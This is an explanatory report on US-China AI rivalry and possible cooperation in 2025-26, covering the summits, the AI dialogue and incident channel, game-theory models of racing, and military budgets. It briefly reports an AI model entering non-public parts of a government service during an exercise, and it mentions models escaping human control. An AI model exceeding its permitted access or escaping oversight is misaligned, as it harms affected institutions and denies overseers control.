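# Can the US-China rivalry in AI give way to cooperation, and what would that free up?

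## Where relations between the two countries stand

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and each government treats the other's progress in it as a danger to its own security. Companies in both countries compete to build frontier models, the most capable AI models of the time. Training and running these models takes a lot of compute, or processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. The US has the advantage here, as the American company Nvidia designs the leading chips. Since October 2022 the US government has used export controls (rules that ban the sale of certain goods or services abroad or require a licence for it) to keep the best chips, and the machines that make them, from Chinese buyers. China also has leverage, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals needed for the strong magnets in motors, cars and missiles.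 The armed forces of both countries are bringing AI into reconnaissance, drones, cyber operations and planning, and each worries that the other will do so first.

Over about a decade, it became common to describe the rivalry as a race. In 1997 the two governments spoke of building a "constructive strategic partnership". In 2017 the first Trump administration named China a strategic competitor, and China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. *Beijing Redefines Stability as Non-Interference* (Nye, Jamestown Foundation, 2026) recounts that in October 2022, the month of the first broad chip controls, the Biden administration described China as the one rival with both the will and the power to reshape the international order. In July 2025 the second Trump administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue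 amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump has said the main thing is to beat China. A government that thinks in those terms has little reason to share information with its rival. The main change of the past year is that the US agreed in 2026 to do so, at least in an emergency.

### From tariff war to truce

In the spring of 2025 Trump raised his new tariffs on most Chinese goods in steps to 145 per cent. China answered with 125 per cent on American goods and began to require licences for exports of several rare earths, which left some Western factories short of magnets. Negotiators cut the rates in Geneva in May, but the dispute escalated again in the autumn. The US extended its export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted firms, China announced much wider controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff.

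Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and stopped the escalation. The US halved the tariff it had imposed over the fentanyl trade, to 10 per cent, and suspended the rule on subsidiaries for a year. China suspended its newest rare-earth controls for the same period and promised to buy soybeans. Each government published its own list of the other's concessions, and the two leaders signed no joint text. Chinese officials still call the deal the Kuala Lumpur arrangement, after the city where negotiators worked it out a few days earlier. The deal left US restrictions on advanced chips unchanged and settled nothing about AI.

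The soybean purchases had a political use as well as a commercial one. Analysts cited by Asia Times thought the Chinese government was fully aware that large purchases would help Trump with rural voters before the November 2026 midterm elections. Trump's party lost those elections, so soybean purchases are now a weaker inducement.

### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Trump visited China in May 2026, a month later than planned, in the first trip there by a US president since his own in 2017. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives the American account, which is mostly a list of sales. China would buy 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year of farm products until 2028, on top of the soybeans. It would also readmit American beef and poultry and address US complaints about rare earth shortages. The leaders agreed that Iran must not have a nuclear weapon and that North Korea should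 give up its own. The White House described two standing bodies as the cornerstone: a Board of Trade to manage commerce in "non-sensitive" goods, and a Board of Investment for talks between the two governments on investment.

China described the sales much more vaguely. Liu (2026) of the Council on Foreign Relations notes in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* that China's commerce ministry gave no timelines, values or volumes for many of them and called the trade and investment results preliminary. Liu takes the boards more seriously than the aircraft orders, because a buyer can delay or quietly revise an order, while a standing body gives both governments a place to resume talks. But the boards were limited to "non-sensitive" matters, which excluded the hardest subjects, among them advanced chips, AI, military technology and export controls.

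CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that the two sides touched on AI and cyber security, but neither government's summary mentioned the contest over technology. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, who leads the economic talks with China, said in May that the two governments were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models. He also said he did not think they would be having this discussion if China were ahead, and that the US would put its own practices and values into the rules and then take them to the rest of the world, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. If Bessent meant this literally, the talks depend on an American lead that Chinese engineers are working to eliminate.

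### One phrase, two readings

After the talks in Beijing, both governments used the same phrase, a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Specialists in arms control use "strategic stability" for a situation in which neither of two nuclear powers could gain by striking first. American officials tend to use it more loosely, to mean lowering the risk of a clash between rivals. Liu shows that the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave the phrase a much broader meaning: competition within "proper limits", respect for China's core interests and path of development, and adherence to the three joint communiqués of 1972 to 1982, which set the terms of US-China relations, above all on Taiwan.

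| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Stated basis | Fairness and reciprocity (May) | Respect, fairness and reciprocity (November) |
| Main use | Keep competition calm enough for trade deals | Set rules of conduct between two great powers |
| Wanted from the other side | Purchases, market access, rare earths | Respect for core interests and for China's own path |
| Taiwan | Absent from the White House fact sheet | The most important issue in the relationship |
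| Time span | None given | Three years and beyond |

The Chinese version adds the word "respect", which is important because Chinese officials link it to their core interests. In November, Bessent used another pair of terms for the relationship, "balance and reciprocity".

Analysts disagree about what the Chinese government wants from the phrase. In *China 5*, published by the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, Lee sees both confidence and anxiety. China's leaders want to appear as equals of the US, but they also have a weak economy and fear that unmanaged competition could end in confrontation. They officially interpret the phrase to include widening common interests and avoiding sharp swings in relations, and Lee thinks it leaves room for cooperation on public health and AI safety. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) gives a narrower explanation, that Xi wants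 to prolong the trade truce, hold off new tariffs and export controls, and gain time.

Nye is the most pessimistic, based on the language China uses. Chinese diplomats rank their country's relationships by label, and the label for the US has dropped from the partnership of 1997, through the "new type of major-country relations" that Xi proposed in 2013, to a formula whose main idea is neither partnership nor cooperation. They also use "constructive" and "stable" for strained relations. Xi told Japan's prime minister in October 2025 that he wanted a constructive and stable relationship, and within about a week the two governments were openly quarreling over Taiwan. Nye reads the new formula as a demand that the US not interfere, which lets China present any new tariff, export control or arms sale to Taiwan as an American breach.

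The point about blame is hard to answer, but the argument from labels is weaker than it looks because one of Nye's own examples counts against it. China and the European Union called their partnership "long-term, stable, and constructive" in 1998, when they were still recovering from the estrangement that followed the Tiananmen killings. By 2003 they had replaced those adjectives with "comprehensive strategic partnership". So the earlier words fit a relationship that is in poor condition now, but they don't indicate whether it will improve or worsen.

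### The AI talks and the Washington visit

Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning official talks on AI. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators attributed this to American fear, saying the US wanted to talk because China was gaining the upper hand and had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. Bessent had given the opposite explanation in May. Each side has thus told its public that its own strength brought about the talks. This may make the talks easier to defend at home, but it gives neither public a reason to accept concessions.

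The first round of AI talks took place in New York in September, on the weekend before Xi's state visit. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it as part of their regular trade consultations, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话；第八轮经贸磋商达成了多项共识*. Bessent called the meeting on trade and AI "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). China's commerce ministry said only that the dialogue had taken place and was the first under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

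Diplomats from the two countries held one round of AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, but no regular talks followed. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the later shift to the trade teams as a practical choice, because those teams meet often and know each other, and predicts that they will steer the AI talks towards export controls and the governance of models. If the trade talks break down, however, the AI talks will have no separate channel in which to continue. Officials who negotiate tariffs, chips and AI safety together may also be tempted to trade safety measures for concessions on tariffs or chips.

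After Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, both governments said they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and named the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the Chinese bulletin, calls them a dialogue on artificial intelligence and says the next round will follow in November. The White House, according to Berkowitz, said "by November".

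Beyond AI, the two governments agreed to speed up work on communications for military crises and to continue the Board of Trade, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough. After three days of ceremony, they extended the Busan truce by only two months, from 10 November 2026 to 10 January 2027, which suggests that trust between them is limited.

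### What the dialogue and the channel are for

Bessent gave the fullest American explanation of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said it should guard against risks that both countries share and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to the same article, when Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

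China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner and asked both sides to make cooperation the main thread, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). For now, the detailed agenda is an American expectation. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary of the September agreement did not list model testing or human control among the subjects.

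The incident channel, which some people have compared to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, is in a similar state. Neither government has said publicly who would staff it, which incidents would oblige them to use it, or what the receiving side should do after a warning. If an AI system in one country got out of its developer's control and broke into computers in the other, the victims might take the intrusion for an attack by a rival power unless they received a quick and credible warning. Christopher LaRoche argues in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article, cited by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria a technical accident could still look like aggression.

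The missing definitions would matter in a case like one from June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service during an internal exercise at the company. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. It is unclear from what the two sides have published whether the US government would have had to call Beijing if the service had been Chinese. A low threshold for calling would lead to many calls and reveal a good deal about each country's laboratories, while a high one might exclude the ambiguous events the line is meant for.

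### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met for the third time in 2026 in Shenzhen, alongside the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), for about an hour. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for constructive strategic stability. It also reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the risks of AI and make sure that it always remains under human control. A longer version, Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), adds that Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", his term for AI.

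It is doubtful that the leaders settled anything more about AI. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reported an agreement on minimum guardrails. But Xinhua reported only Xi's view of what the two countries should do, and such an agreement would have been a sharp turn for Trump after what he said in September. It is safer to assume that the leaders discussed guardrails but didn't adopt any.

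The two countries have made some progress on trade. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the Board of Trade is to settle tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and that China's commerce ministry said the board held its first meeting by video on 13 November. The White House had announced in September that the board was already at work. Ng also describes hand-holding, a hug and a rare airport welcome from Xi, but the US had caused new friction by tightening its restrictions on advanced AI chips shortly before the two leaders met. Outside the summits' main business, the two countries have an agreement on human involvement in military AI and, with Russia, a declaration on nuclear war.

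On 17 November the governments had still announced no date for the November session of the AI dialogue, and as of 5 December neither appears to have reported a separate session. Officials may have folded it into the Shenzhen summit, since Bessent had said that meeting would advance the dialogue.

Trump says his fourth meeting of the year with Xi is still on, at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. He told Fox News that Xi was coming and that they would meet in Miami, Russian state television's Kolinichenko (2026) reported in *Трамп* on 5 December. Trump said much the same in a speech in Florida, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). Neither report includes confirmation from China.

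### Truce, détente, accommodation, cooperation

A government can plan its budget around some kinds of improvement in relations but not others. A truce suspends particular measures, usually until a fixed date, and both sides keep the measures ready for use. Détente lowers tension between rivals but leaves the causes of the rivalry in place. The rivals meet regularly and warn each other of accidents, but they may continue to arm. Accommodation is a lasting settlement in which each power accepts the other's position and limits its efforts to weaken it, while still competing in some fields. In a cooperative relationship, the two would also pursue common aims with shared people and money, and neither would plan its forces mainly against the other.

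The agreements of 2025 and 2026 created a trade truce that expires within weeks. They also began a détente in security and AI, with regular meetings between the leaders, work on military crisis communications, and an incident channel that both governments have accepted in principle but not yet explained.

Accommodation means accepting the other side's position and showing restraint. There is some sign of acceptance in what American officials have said. Trump has endorsed a Chinese formula, and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, repeated it at a security conference in Singapore in May. According to Nye, the retired Chinese colonel Zhou Bo took this as the first American recognition of China as a peer. There is little sign of restraint. The US tightened its chip restrictions on the eve of a friendly summit, and China, as Nye notes, continues to build up its armed forces and press its neighbours.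 Liu concluded after Beijing that the core sources of the rivalry remained untouched. The conservative Heritage Foundation, which starts from a much more hawkish position, reached nearly the same view in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). It concluded that strategic competition had not changed and that future meetings would manage tensions without resolving the conflicts behind them.

The action plan could change this judgement. It would be a step towards accommodation if it named things each government will stop doing to hold the other back, and the chip controls are the obvious candidate. If it only schedules more meetings, it will make the détente more regular.

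## Why both sides race when both might prefer not to

Xi says that AI must always remain under human control and Trump says he wants guardrails, yet neither has offered to slow down his own country's companies. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears in the US: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does too, and China won't. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reasons similarly about rival companies. He expects AI to match his own skills within about a year, but he thinks other companies' models would improve even if he stopped working. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote in a September blog post quoted in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026).

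The weak step is "China won't", because it treats the rival's choice as fixed. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) identifies a similar gap in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the Persian-Afghan border. The memorandum compared what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It never considered the case in which neither did.

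### The security dilemma

Jervis, an American political scientist, wanted to explain how states that are content with what they have can still arm against each other. Part of his explanation is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe, so both arm. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy big enough to protect its shipping. A navy that size could also raid coasts and cut off colonies, so it threatened Germany whatever the British intended. When Germany built a large fleet of its own, the British saw it only as a threat to them.

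Governments make the problem worse when they assume that everyone can see their good intentions. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told a Senate hearing that any nation that felt threatened by the NATO treaty must have a guilty conscience. A government that believes this will take every protest as proof of hostile plans. The chip controls have had a similar effect. American officials defend them as national security measures, but Xiao, who works on international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reports in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026) that many people in China believe the US talks about security in order to contain Chinese development.

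According to Jervis, the dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack and when preparations for the two look different. With AI, those preparations look much the same. A data centre that helps design medicines can also support cyberattacks, and a model that finds software flaws can be used to repair them or to break in. Xiao adds that AI systems are opaque and change quickly, which makes a rival's intentions hard to verify. Even a government that was sure of its rival's current leaders would have to worry that their successors might not feel bound by old promises (the commitment problem).

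### Two games

Game theorists simplify the situation to two countries, A and B, which each choose to hold back or race. The result depends on how A ranks the four possible outcomes. B's ranking is the same with the roles swapped. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Outcome | Payoff to A in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff to A in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| A races alone | 5 | 2 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
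| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| A holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 1 instead of 0. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

In the stag hunt, named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, but a hunter who expects someone else to run after a rabbit will chase one too. In this game A wants to hold back as long as B does, and races only out of fear that B will. Reassurance can therefore solve a stag hunt, but not a prisoner's dilemma, where a government would want to race even if it were sure the other would hold back.

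The two columns differ in one number, the value of racing alone, so the main question is how much a country would gain by being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at every mental task. Those who favour racing think the leader could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate every other country. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt this in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that domination might need a very long lead, which is hard to keep. Catching up costs less than going first, and a well-resourced state can steal a finished model. A country that expects to lose could also sabotage the leader's data centres.

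They concede that AI systems which speed up AI research could turn a short lead into a long one. Building such systems is now an open aim in China as well. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) says the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The more such plans succeed, the more each government will think it could gain by racing instead of cooperating.

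A country's willingness to hold back also depends on how much it would suffer if its rival did not. Jervis gives the example of the American debate about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the US had a large enough margin of safety to let the Soviet Union get ahead for a while. Supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. A government can wait to see what its rival does if it expects to survive a period in second place. Otherwise, it will race at the first ambiguous sign that its rival is racing.

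### How soon cheating must come to light

Governments make this choice many times, so a country that cheats on an agreement may pay for it later. Suppose that both hold back until one catches the other cheating, and that from then on both race for good. The calculation uses the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma above, with their usual letters:

- T = 5 is the temptation, what a country gets in each period when it races alone.
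- R = 3 is the reward when both hold back.
- P = 1 is the punishment when both race.
- S = 0 is what a country gets when it holds back alone.
- d is the discount factor, the value today of one point in the next period. At d = 0.9, a government values that point at 0.9. The factor can also cover the chance that the arrangement ends for some other reason, such as a change of president.
- k is the number of periods before the other side catches the cheating.

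A country that keeps the agreement gets R in every period. One that cheats gets T for k periods and P after that. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

dᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The top of the fraction is what cheating adds in each period before discovery, and the bottom is how far the cheat's payoff falls afterwards. Here the fraction is 2/4, or 0.5. At d = 0.9, d⁶ is about 0.53 and d⁷ about 0.48, so the agreement survives if cheating is discovered within six periods. Keeping the agreement is worth 30 points in total, while cheating is worth 28.7 if discovery takes six periods and 30.9 if it takes seven.

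Now suppose racing alone is worth 20. The fraction rises to 17/19, or about 0.895. One period of delay is just tolerable, since 0.9 is slightly more than 0.895, but two periods are too many. The next table adds two milder cases.

| Racing alone (T) | Both racing (P) | Threshold for dᵏ | Longest tolerable delay at d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 6 periods |
| 20 | 1 | 0.895 | 1 period |
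| 5 | 0 | 0.40 | 8 periods |
| 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 10 periods |

A bigger prize leaves much less time to discover cheating, and impatience shortens that time further. With a prize of 20 and d = 0.8, the agreement fails even if the other side discovers the cheating after one period. The length of a period depends on how fast a secret lead grows, and in AI it could be months. The formula also assumes that the victim can still retaliate. If one country could win for good before the other noticed, it would have no later punishment to fear, and only earlier detection could save the agreement.

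S doesn't appear in the formula because a country never gets that payoff by cheating. But a country deciding whether to trust its rival will think about S a great deal.

### Models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses once how much care to take. Less care makes a team faster but makes a disaster more likely if it wins. The danger rises with the number of teams and with the enmity between them, meaning how much each team would mind a rival's victory. Surprisingly, it also rises when the teams know more about each other's abilities, because a team that knows its lead is small will cut back on safety to keep it.

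That result, which seems to count against openness between rivals, comes from a race that the teams run only once, so a team that learns its rival is cutting corners has no later turn to respond. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from a full stop to top speed. Safety research advances at a constant pace g, a fraction of that top speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Unless that disaster happens, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, while its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

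The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, measured as a single average rate of disaster:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a joint slowdown. Each can gain by racing, whatever the other does.
- Above (1 − g)α, a leader would slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing, so permanent racing by both is no longer stable.
- Between the two limits, both racing and a joint slowdown are stable, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects from the other. This is the stag hunt again.

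In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, and the danger is 0.9, which falls in the middle range between the limits of 0.5 and 1. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396 for each unit of current profit, against 0.3448 if it races. The difference is only about 1.5 per cent, but the leader still races. By their formula, two firms that start level and slow down together would get 0.40 each.

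Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm hide its newest model for a while. In the middle range, a joint slowdown works only if the rival finds out soon enough, as in the worked example. A firm that races in secret for time L gains a lead of (1 − g) × L before its rival can respond. So openness helps while rivals can still react, but adds to the danger when they are in a final sprint. Faster safety research also makes a slowdown easier to sustain, because firms give up less speed to keep pace with it.

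The model is about firms, although the authors think it might also apply to the US and China. The main difficulty in applying it to them is that a leading firm earns more but never gains the power to stop its rival, whereas many people in both governments fear that a leading country would. The firms in the model also know how great the danger is, while governments have to guess and may guess differently.

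### How much danger would be enough

Danger removes the temptation to race alone only if it also threatens a country that does so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, joint restraint 3, joint racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They cut joint racing to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, but racing alone is still worth more than joint restraint. They reach a stag hunt only after reducing racing alone to 3, because they doubt that the winner could dominate, and raising joint restraint to 5 for the benefits of working together. These numbers are judgements, not measurements, but they show which beliefs would have to change for each side to prefer restraint when the other also holds back.

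The argument could go further, because a country that races alone can also lose control of its AI. Suppose racing alone carries a chance q of a disaster for everyone, and joint restraint carries none. If joint restraint is worth 3, the table gives the value of q above which a country would rather hold back with its rival than race alone.

| | Disaster counts as 0 | Disaster counts as −100 |
|---|---|---|
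| Winning alone is worth 5 | 40% | 2% |
| Winning alone is worth 20 | 85% | 14% |

Two governments could therefore agree on the odds and still choose differently. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works at the American AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. If a government took 10 per cent as the risk of racing alone and counted disaster as −100, it would hold back for a prize of 5 but race for a prize of 20.

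Even a large shared danger wouldn't guarantee restraint. If B is going to race anyway, A faces most of the danger whatever it does, and by racing it can at least avoid falling behind. If racing together is so dangerous that each side would rather hold back alone, the game becomes Chicken, named after the dare in which two drivers head straight for each other. Each side tries to convince the other that it won't swerve. Jervis warns that a country can use a rival's fear in this way to extract concessions. The government more frightened of AI would therefore be in a weaker bargaining position.

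### What the two governments seem to believe

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published *How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance*, signed Qing Yuan (2026). In an unusually stark warning, Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan adds that no country can handle such risks alone. This is close to the belief that would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage in a shorter article on 27 November, so the editors evidently stood by it.

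Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called one sentence in the essay the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. But the essay is long and also covers deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and the gap between rich and poor countries. Some readers may take the sentence as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and some Chinese readers understand the term for "explosion" more loosely, as a "burst". Qing Yuan doesn't call for slower development, and wants to leave industry room to experiment. Qing Yuan also blames "individual countries" and their repeated export controls for the loss of trust that has stalled work on military AI and joint risk assessment, and suggests starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

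China's government sounded different two months earlier, when it dismissed a week of alarm in Silicon Valley as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). The column argues that the government's more immediate fear was of people using AI to tear society apart. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the government also saw the calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. Jervis's analysis suggests that warnings from a rival are hard to believe because a state that wants another to cooperate has good reason to exaggerate the consequences of failing to do so, and the other state knows this.

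The American evidence is just as mixed. Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", and that superintelligence "may be too super", but in September he was reluctant to accept guardrails that might end the US lead. The clearest warnings come from the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to "pace the frontier", and the heads of several rival companies supported him. More than 1,300 people signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make such pacing possible. Many people who build AI hold this view, but the president may not share it.

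Smith thinks the answer is to make China "properly scared". Xiao argues instead that both countries understand the risks but don't trust each other to act with restraint. Xiao's explanation has become more plausible since *Qiushi* published its essay, at least for the part of the Chinese leadership that the journal represents. Western officials, Xiao says, tend to think that rules and openness build trust gradually, while Chinese officials more often want trust in place before they cooperate. Xiao therefore proposes that the two countries start with steps that need little trust, such as reporting AI accidents. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun suggests that the two countries think of themselves as "co-risk bearers" even while they compete.

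So far both governments have mostly made statements, which require little sacrifice. If either gave up something it valued because of the danger, such as a training run or an export restriction, that would be stronger evidence that it would prefer not to race.

### The case for seeking dominance

The American political scientist John Mearsheimer would expect even sincere belief in the danger to change little. His theory of offensive realism, set out in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), starts from the fact that no authority stands above states to protect them. Every great power has some means of attacking others, and no state can be certain what another intends, least of all in twenty years' time. The safest course is to become so strong that nobody dares to attack. On this view, two states can become rivals without misunderstanding each other. If AI offers a chance of dominance,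 the theory predicts that each will try for it and accept limits only when it is losing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reply also appeals to national self-interest. They argue that dominance is worth seeking only if the winner can keep it, and a country that rushes may lose control of the system it hoped to use. Even if it kept control, a rival might have a strong reason to attack first, before its own defeat became permanent. Cooperation also doesn't require trusting the other side's intentions, because governments can check what a rival does and penalize cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit, however, that there are few concrete proposals for strong enough penalties.

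They also argue that a country which races makes its rival more likely to race, so fear of a race can start one. This is a good argument against treating China's choice as fixed. Their 2025 claim that no race had yet begun is weaker. They based it on low government spending on the most advanced models, researchers still moving between countries, and companies releasing many models openly. Since then, the US has tightened its chip controls again, and Chinese companies have begun to talk publicly about AI that improves itself.

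Mearsheimer is right that intentions are uncertain, and states have misjudged them in both directions. Jervis recalls that Britain, anxious not to repeat the mistakes that led to the First World War, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. When a rival's intentions are unclear, Jervis advises inspecting and breaking one large bargain into many small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has kept its word before it risks more. China would lose little if it shared a method for testing models and got nothing useful in return, but it could lose a great deal if it stopped training its best models and the US secretly carried on.

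## What the rivalry costs and how much a settlement could release

The payoffs in those games were invented, but both governments publish military budgets that can be used to estimate what racing costs and what a settlement might save. The hard part is working out how much of each budget exists because of the other country.

### What the two countries spend

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) tries to count military spending in the same way for every country. Its totals include soldiers' pay and pensions, weapons, military research, military space programmes, aid to foreign armies, and paramilitary forces trained for war. They leave out veterans' benefits and civil defence. SIPRI (2026) gives these figures for 2025:

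| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 2025 | $954 billion | about $336 billion |
| Change from 2024, after inflation | −7.5% | +7.4% |
| Change from 2016, after inflation | +11% | +62% |
| Military burden in 2016 | 3.4% of GDP | 1.7% of GDP |
| Military burden in 2025 | 3.1% of GDP | 1.7% of GDP |

The United States and China together account for about 45 per cent of the world's military spending. The fall in American spending in 2025 had little to do with China. The US approved no new military aid for Ukraine that year, and SIPRI counts such aid as spending by the donor. The fall will probably be brief, since Congress approved more than $1 trillion for 2026, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter. China's spending has risen for 31 years in a row, the longest run in SIPRI's records.

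The Chinese government's own figure is lower, at 1.91 trillion yuan ($277 billion) of planned defence spending in 2026, according to AFP's *China raises defence budget by 7% for 2026* (2026). That is an increase of 7 per cent, after 7.2 per cent in each of the two previous years, according to China Daily's *China proposes 7% increase in defense budget for 2026*.

### The $1.5 trillion request

In April 2026 Trump asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for defense in fiscal 2027, the budget year that began on 1 October. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, puts the increase at $445 billion, or about 44 per cent, and says it would be the largest since the Korean War. The administration sought $1.15 trillion of this through the normal annual budget, 28 per cent more than the year before, according to Breaking Defense's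 *Trump proposes $1.5 trillion defense budget, banking on $350 billion from reconciliation* (2026). It sought the other $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority.

Congress has agreed to neither part. In July, Senate Democrats blocked the annual defence policy bill in protest at the war with Iran (ABC News, *Senate Democrats block $1 trillion defense bill in protest over Iran war*, 2026). But the $350 billion package has struggled mainly because of Republicans. House Republicans offered only $60 billion of it in July, and the Senate held no vote before the midterm elections (Mesa, *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*, 2026). In November, House Republicans said the package could not pass without spending cuts (Santaliz, *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*, 2026). Democrats take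 over both chambers in January, which will close this route.

The annual budget has gone a little better. The Senate Appropriations Committee backed a $1.073 trillion Pentagon bill, after adding nearly $69 billion that the administration had wanted as one-time money. The committee called this the largest annual investment of its kind in US history after inflation, but noted in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that it was only 3.22 per cent of GDP. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) report in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that by 3 December the government was running on temporary funding that ends on the 11th, and the two parties had not agreed on a full-year defence budget. They quote Todd Harrison, a budget expert at the American Enterprise Institute, who saw "zero" chance of Congress approving even the $1.15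 trillion.

Treating $1.5 trillion as the cost of the rivalry would therefore be a mistake, as would counting a reduction from that figure as a saving. A 10 per cent cut would still leave $1.35 trillion, far more than the US has been spending.

### How much China really spends

China's official military budget leaves out several things that other countries count. SIPRI adds items including the paramilitary People's Armed Police, the coast guard, some military research and construction, and payments to soldiers who leave the forces. For 2025 these additions raise the total by about 35 per cent, from roughly $250 billion to $336 billion. The Pentagon estimated in a December 2024 report to Congress that China spends 40 to 90 per cent more than it announces, or $330 billion to $450 billion for 2024.

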